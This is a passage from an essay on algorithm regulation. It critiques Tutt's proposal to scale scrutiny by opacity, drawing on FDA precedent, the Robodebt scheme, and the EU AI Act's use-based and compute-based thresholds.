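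Even with a clear standard, a court would have to trace the harm to a cause. Suppose a company screens job applicants with a learning algorithm that turns out to favor men. The cause might be a bug in the design, a typing error in the code, training data that reflects discrimination in society at large, or an unlucky accident. A trading program that loses money may have relied on a real pattern that didn't hold this time, or on a meaningless quirk of its training data.

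Responsibility is harder still to assign when several companies contribute to an algorithm. One might give away the code, another might sell the training data, and a third might adapt both for a use that neither had imagined. If an employee also has to confirm every trade the program makes, the court must divide the blame between the employee and the program.

Tutt concludes that lawsuits and damaged reputations would correct faults too slowly, especially when the harm builds over years or comes from a rare but severe error. Since careful design and testing could prevent many of these harms, he wants experts to review certain algorithms before release.

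The argument is strongest for algorithms that are both hard to understand and able to do serious damage. If a program recommends bad films, waiting for complaints does little harm. Opacity also has little to do with why responsibility is hard to assign, because it would be just as hard to assign if several companies had adapted a short program that everyone could read.

### Three grounds borrowed from finance

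Tutt gives three grounds for a central agency, under the headings "Complexity", "Opacity" and "Dangerousness", but the first two headings do not fit their paragraphs. Under "Complexity", he writes that the most worrying algorithms are "by their nature opaque", so it takes an expert to judge their benefits and harms. Under "Opacity", he discusses tracing responsibility and the slowness of lawsuits. The paragraph under "Dangerousness" fits its heading and gives the examples of algorithms that run a power grid, assist in surgery or drive a car.

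Tutt's footnotes explain the confusion by showing that he took the three grounds from *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, in which Posner and Weyl proposed barring firms from selling new financial products until an agency had approved them. Their criteria were the need for expertise, delayed and uncertain feedback, and how much harm was possible. A television buyer knows their own taste better than any official and soon finds out if the set is bad. A patient, however, usually cannot judge a medicine, its side effects may take years to appear, and a bad one may kill. Posner and Weyl thought finance resembled medicine in these respects because the weaknesses of some financial products appear only in a once-in-a-lifetime crisis.

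Tutt keeps the order of Posner and Weyl's criteria but relabels the need for expertise as "Complexity" and slow feedback as "Opacity". The original labels are clearer, and they make a gap in the argument easier to see. Posner and Weyl used these criteria to show that a whole class of products needed an agency, not to rank the products within it. Their agency would judge an individual product mainly by whether people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling, which is a question about its effects. Tutt's table turns one reason for having an agency into a scale for sorting everything the agency reviews, and the article doesn't give the separate argument this step needs.

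### Drugs and medical devices

Tutt comes closest to arguing that more opaque algorithms need more scrutiny when he compares algorithms to drugs. Scientists often do not know exactly how a drug produces its benefits and harms, and he expects the same to be true of the most important future algorithms.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument for testing. The FDA approves a drug when controlled trials show that it is effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The maker does not have to show how the drug works, and if nobody knows, the label must say so. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. An agency for algorithms could likewise approve a program that nobody can explain, as long as tests showed it was safe for its intended use.

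But this does little to support ranking by opacity, because a drug whose mechanism is well understood has to meet the same legal standard as one whose mechanism is unknown.

The disasters in Tutt's history of the FDA do not much support tying scrutiny to opacity either. In 1937, a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting liquid, to make it easier for children to swallow. The company did not test the mixture for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died. The next year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs before sale. But the danger was not hard to understand, because the FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was a deadly poison. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide, is a better example of a hidden danger. Testing before sale was the right response in both cases, whether or not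 the danger was hard to understand.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes based on their intended use and risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes implanted pacemakers, which generally need approval before sale. A mechanical heart valve is easy to understand, but it is in Class III because the patient may die if it sticks. An agency that copied this scale would sort algorithms by danger.

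Approval is also harder to design for algorithms than for drugs, because a company can change its software every week, while a pill's formula stays the same after the trial. The agency would have to decide which changes require a new test. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organization that studies the social effects of AI, treats the FDA as a source of lessons for regulating AI rather than as a model to copy.

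Waiting for approval can also cause deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who had said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they were "proven safe", like drugs. According to the article, the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. If Tutt is right that the same quality makes learning algorithms both valuable and hazardous, a scale based on opacity would delay many of the most useful programs. That is a good reason to require evidence of possible harm, in addition to opacity, before delaying a program.

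### What disclosure can cure

People also use "opaque" for several problems. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. She illustrated the mismatch with a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not break the task into such steps. Even an expert who can see every weight may therefore be unable to say why it classified a 3 as an 8.

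Disclosure can end secrecy, at least for those who see the details. Tutt's range of disclosure rules, adapted from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, also varies in who sees the details and when. Under the mildest rule, a company would give a small group of outside experts a cursory look, perhaps years later.

Publishing the code does not help people who cannot read it. They need someone to read it for them, which is a good argument for an expert agency. The argument applies to ordinary programs as well as learned ones, since most people cannot read either.

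For the digit reader, neither disclosure nor expertise is enough. Publishing its test results would still help, because users could learn how often it makes mistakes and on which kinds of handwriting, though not why. Tutt similarly proposes that companies disclose which errors their algorithms are most likely to make. He also hopes that programmers can sometimes discover which hidden features make a black box effective, then use them to build a more transparent program that performs as well.

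Only this last kind of opacity belongs to the algorithm itself, so it is the only kind the table could measure. An agency that relied on the table would miss harm caused by secrecy or by officials who ignored what they knew.

### A simple rule that did great harm

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case against ranking algorithms by opacity. From 2015, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. These benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records generally covered a whole year. The program divided the annual income by 26, assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight, and compared it with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government demanded that the person explain the difference, often with payslips several years old, or repay the supposed debt.

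For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other half. The program spreads the annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$400, the program would calculate an overpayment of A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$3,900 in all, even though the student owes nothing.

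In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission into the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

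The calculation was Type 0 because it followed fixed instructions, and anyone could have checked it with school arithmetic. Many recipients did not know how the government had arrived at their debts, but this was because it had not told them, not because the calculation was complex. Officials had less excuse, since government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law.

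Robodebt supports Tutt's point that lawsuits are slow. The government did not concede in court that a debt raised under the scheme was unlawful until November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. An independent review before launch could have prevented the harm. But the delay had nothing to do with an inscrutable algorithm, so the case for review before release also applies to algorithms that are easy to understand.

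### Danger as a separate ground

Tutt partly answers this objection. He treats danger as a separate ground for scrutiny and writes that even most machine-learning algorithms are "no cause for concern", giving harmless film recommenders as an example. He clearly does not think opacity alone justifies strict regulation.

Tutt is less clear about whether an algorithm must be opaque to warrant scrutiny. If his phrase "opaque, complex, and dangerous" means that an algorithm must be all three, Robodebt would escape scrutiny because it was neither opaque nor complex. It would also escape under his exemption for deterministic and predictable programs.

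Tutt's sample performance standards are a better answer, because they depend on what an algorithm is for. A self-driving car would have to cause fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles and also meet the limit of 1.13 fatal accidents. The maker of a stock-trading program would have to predict, with 95% confidence, how much the program's returns would vary, and report the figure to investors. An agency could write a similar standard for debt notices, such as a maximum error rate, which Robodebt would have failed to meet.

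These standards apply whether or not anyone can explain the algorithm, but some of them would take a lot of evidence to meet. If fatal accidents happened independently and at a constant rate equal to the limit, 1.13 per 100 million miles, the chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without one would be e^(−1.13*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.65. A maker would therefore need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer than the limit. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to drive that far. The limit on injuries is much easier to test, because just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

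Opacity does affect how much testing an algorithm needs. If engineers understand how a car's software chooses when to brake, they can rule out some failures by analysis and concentrate their tests on the rest. If they don't, they have to rely much more on test driving. This suggests that the scale would be more defensible if the agency used danger to decide whether to examine an algorithm and opacity to decide how much testing to require.

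### Intended use and training compute in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases scrutiny mainly on what people use a system for, rather than on how opaque it is. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, does give opacity as a reason for having rules, because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision and so may struggle to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in surgery. Most other systems face few duties or none.

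The EU's AI Act sorts systems by use, so it easily separates a film recommender from a surgical system, which the five types fail to do. However, the Act applies only to AI systems, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act lists reclaiming public benefits as a high-risk use, but it probably would not cover a simple averaging formula like Robodebt's. The EU has thus kept a version of the exemption for Type 0, whose main weakness is that simple programs can cause harm without being regulated.

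Amendments to the EU AI Act in 2026 changed its deadlines more than the criteria that trigger its rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main high-risk rules will apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, while a second group has until August 2028. The EU also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), the amended law keeps its risk-based approach. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

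Intended use is a poor guide to a general-purpose model, because the same model can write poems and search for software flaws. For these models, the Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the maker must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The maker can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Compute is more practical to use than opacity because a company can estimate it before training begins, while there is no agreed unit for how hard a model is to explain.

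Compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted the Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90–99% of the total compute, and more compute reliably produced stronger models. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that developers now rely heavily on other methods, including training on text written by models and further training in reasoning. Regulators' counts often leave out the compute these methods use.

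Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

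It is less immediately damaging to the EU's rule, since a model can use fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still be well above 10²⁵. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to ability as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

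Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods. But it doesn't reflect what a model gains from later training by trial and error, including much of its skill at writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

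Neither compute nor loss measures opacity. Giraffe trained for three days on a single machine, which puts it far below the EU's compute threshold, yet its features are as hard to interpret as those of many much larger networks. It is probably right that Giraffe falls below the threshold, since it only plays chess.
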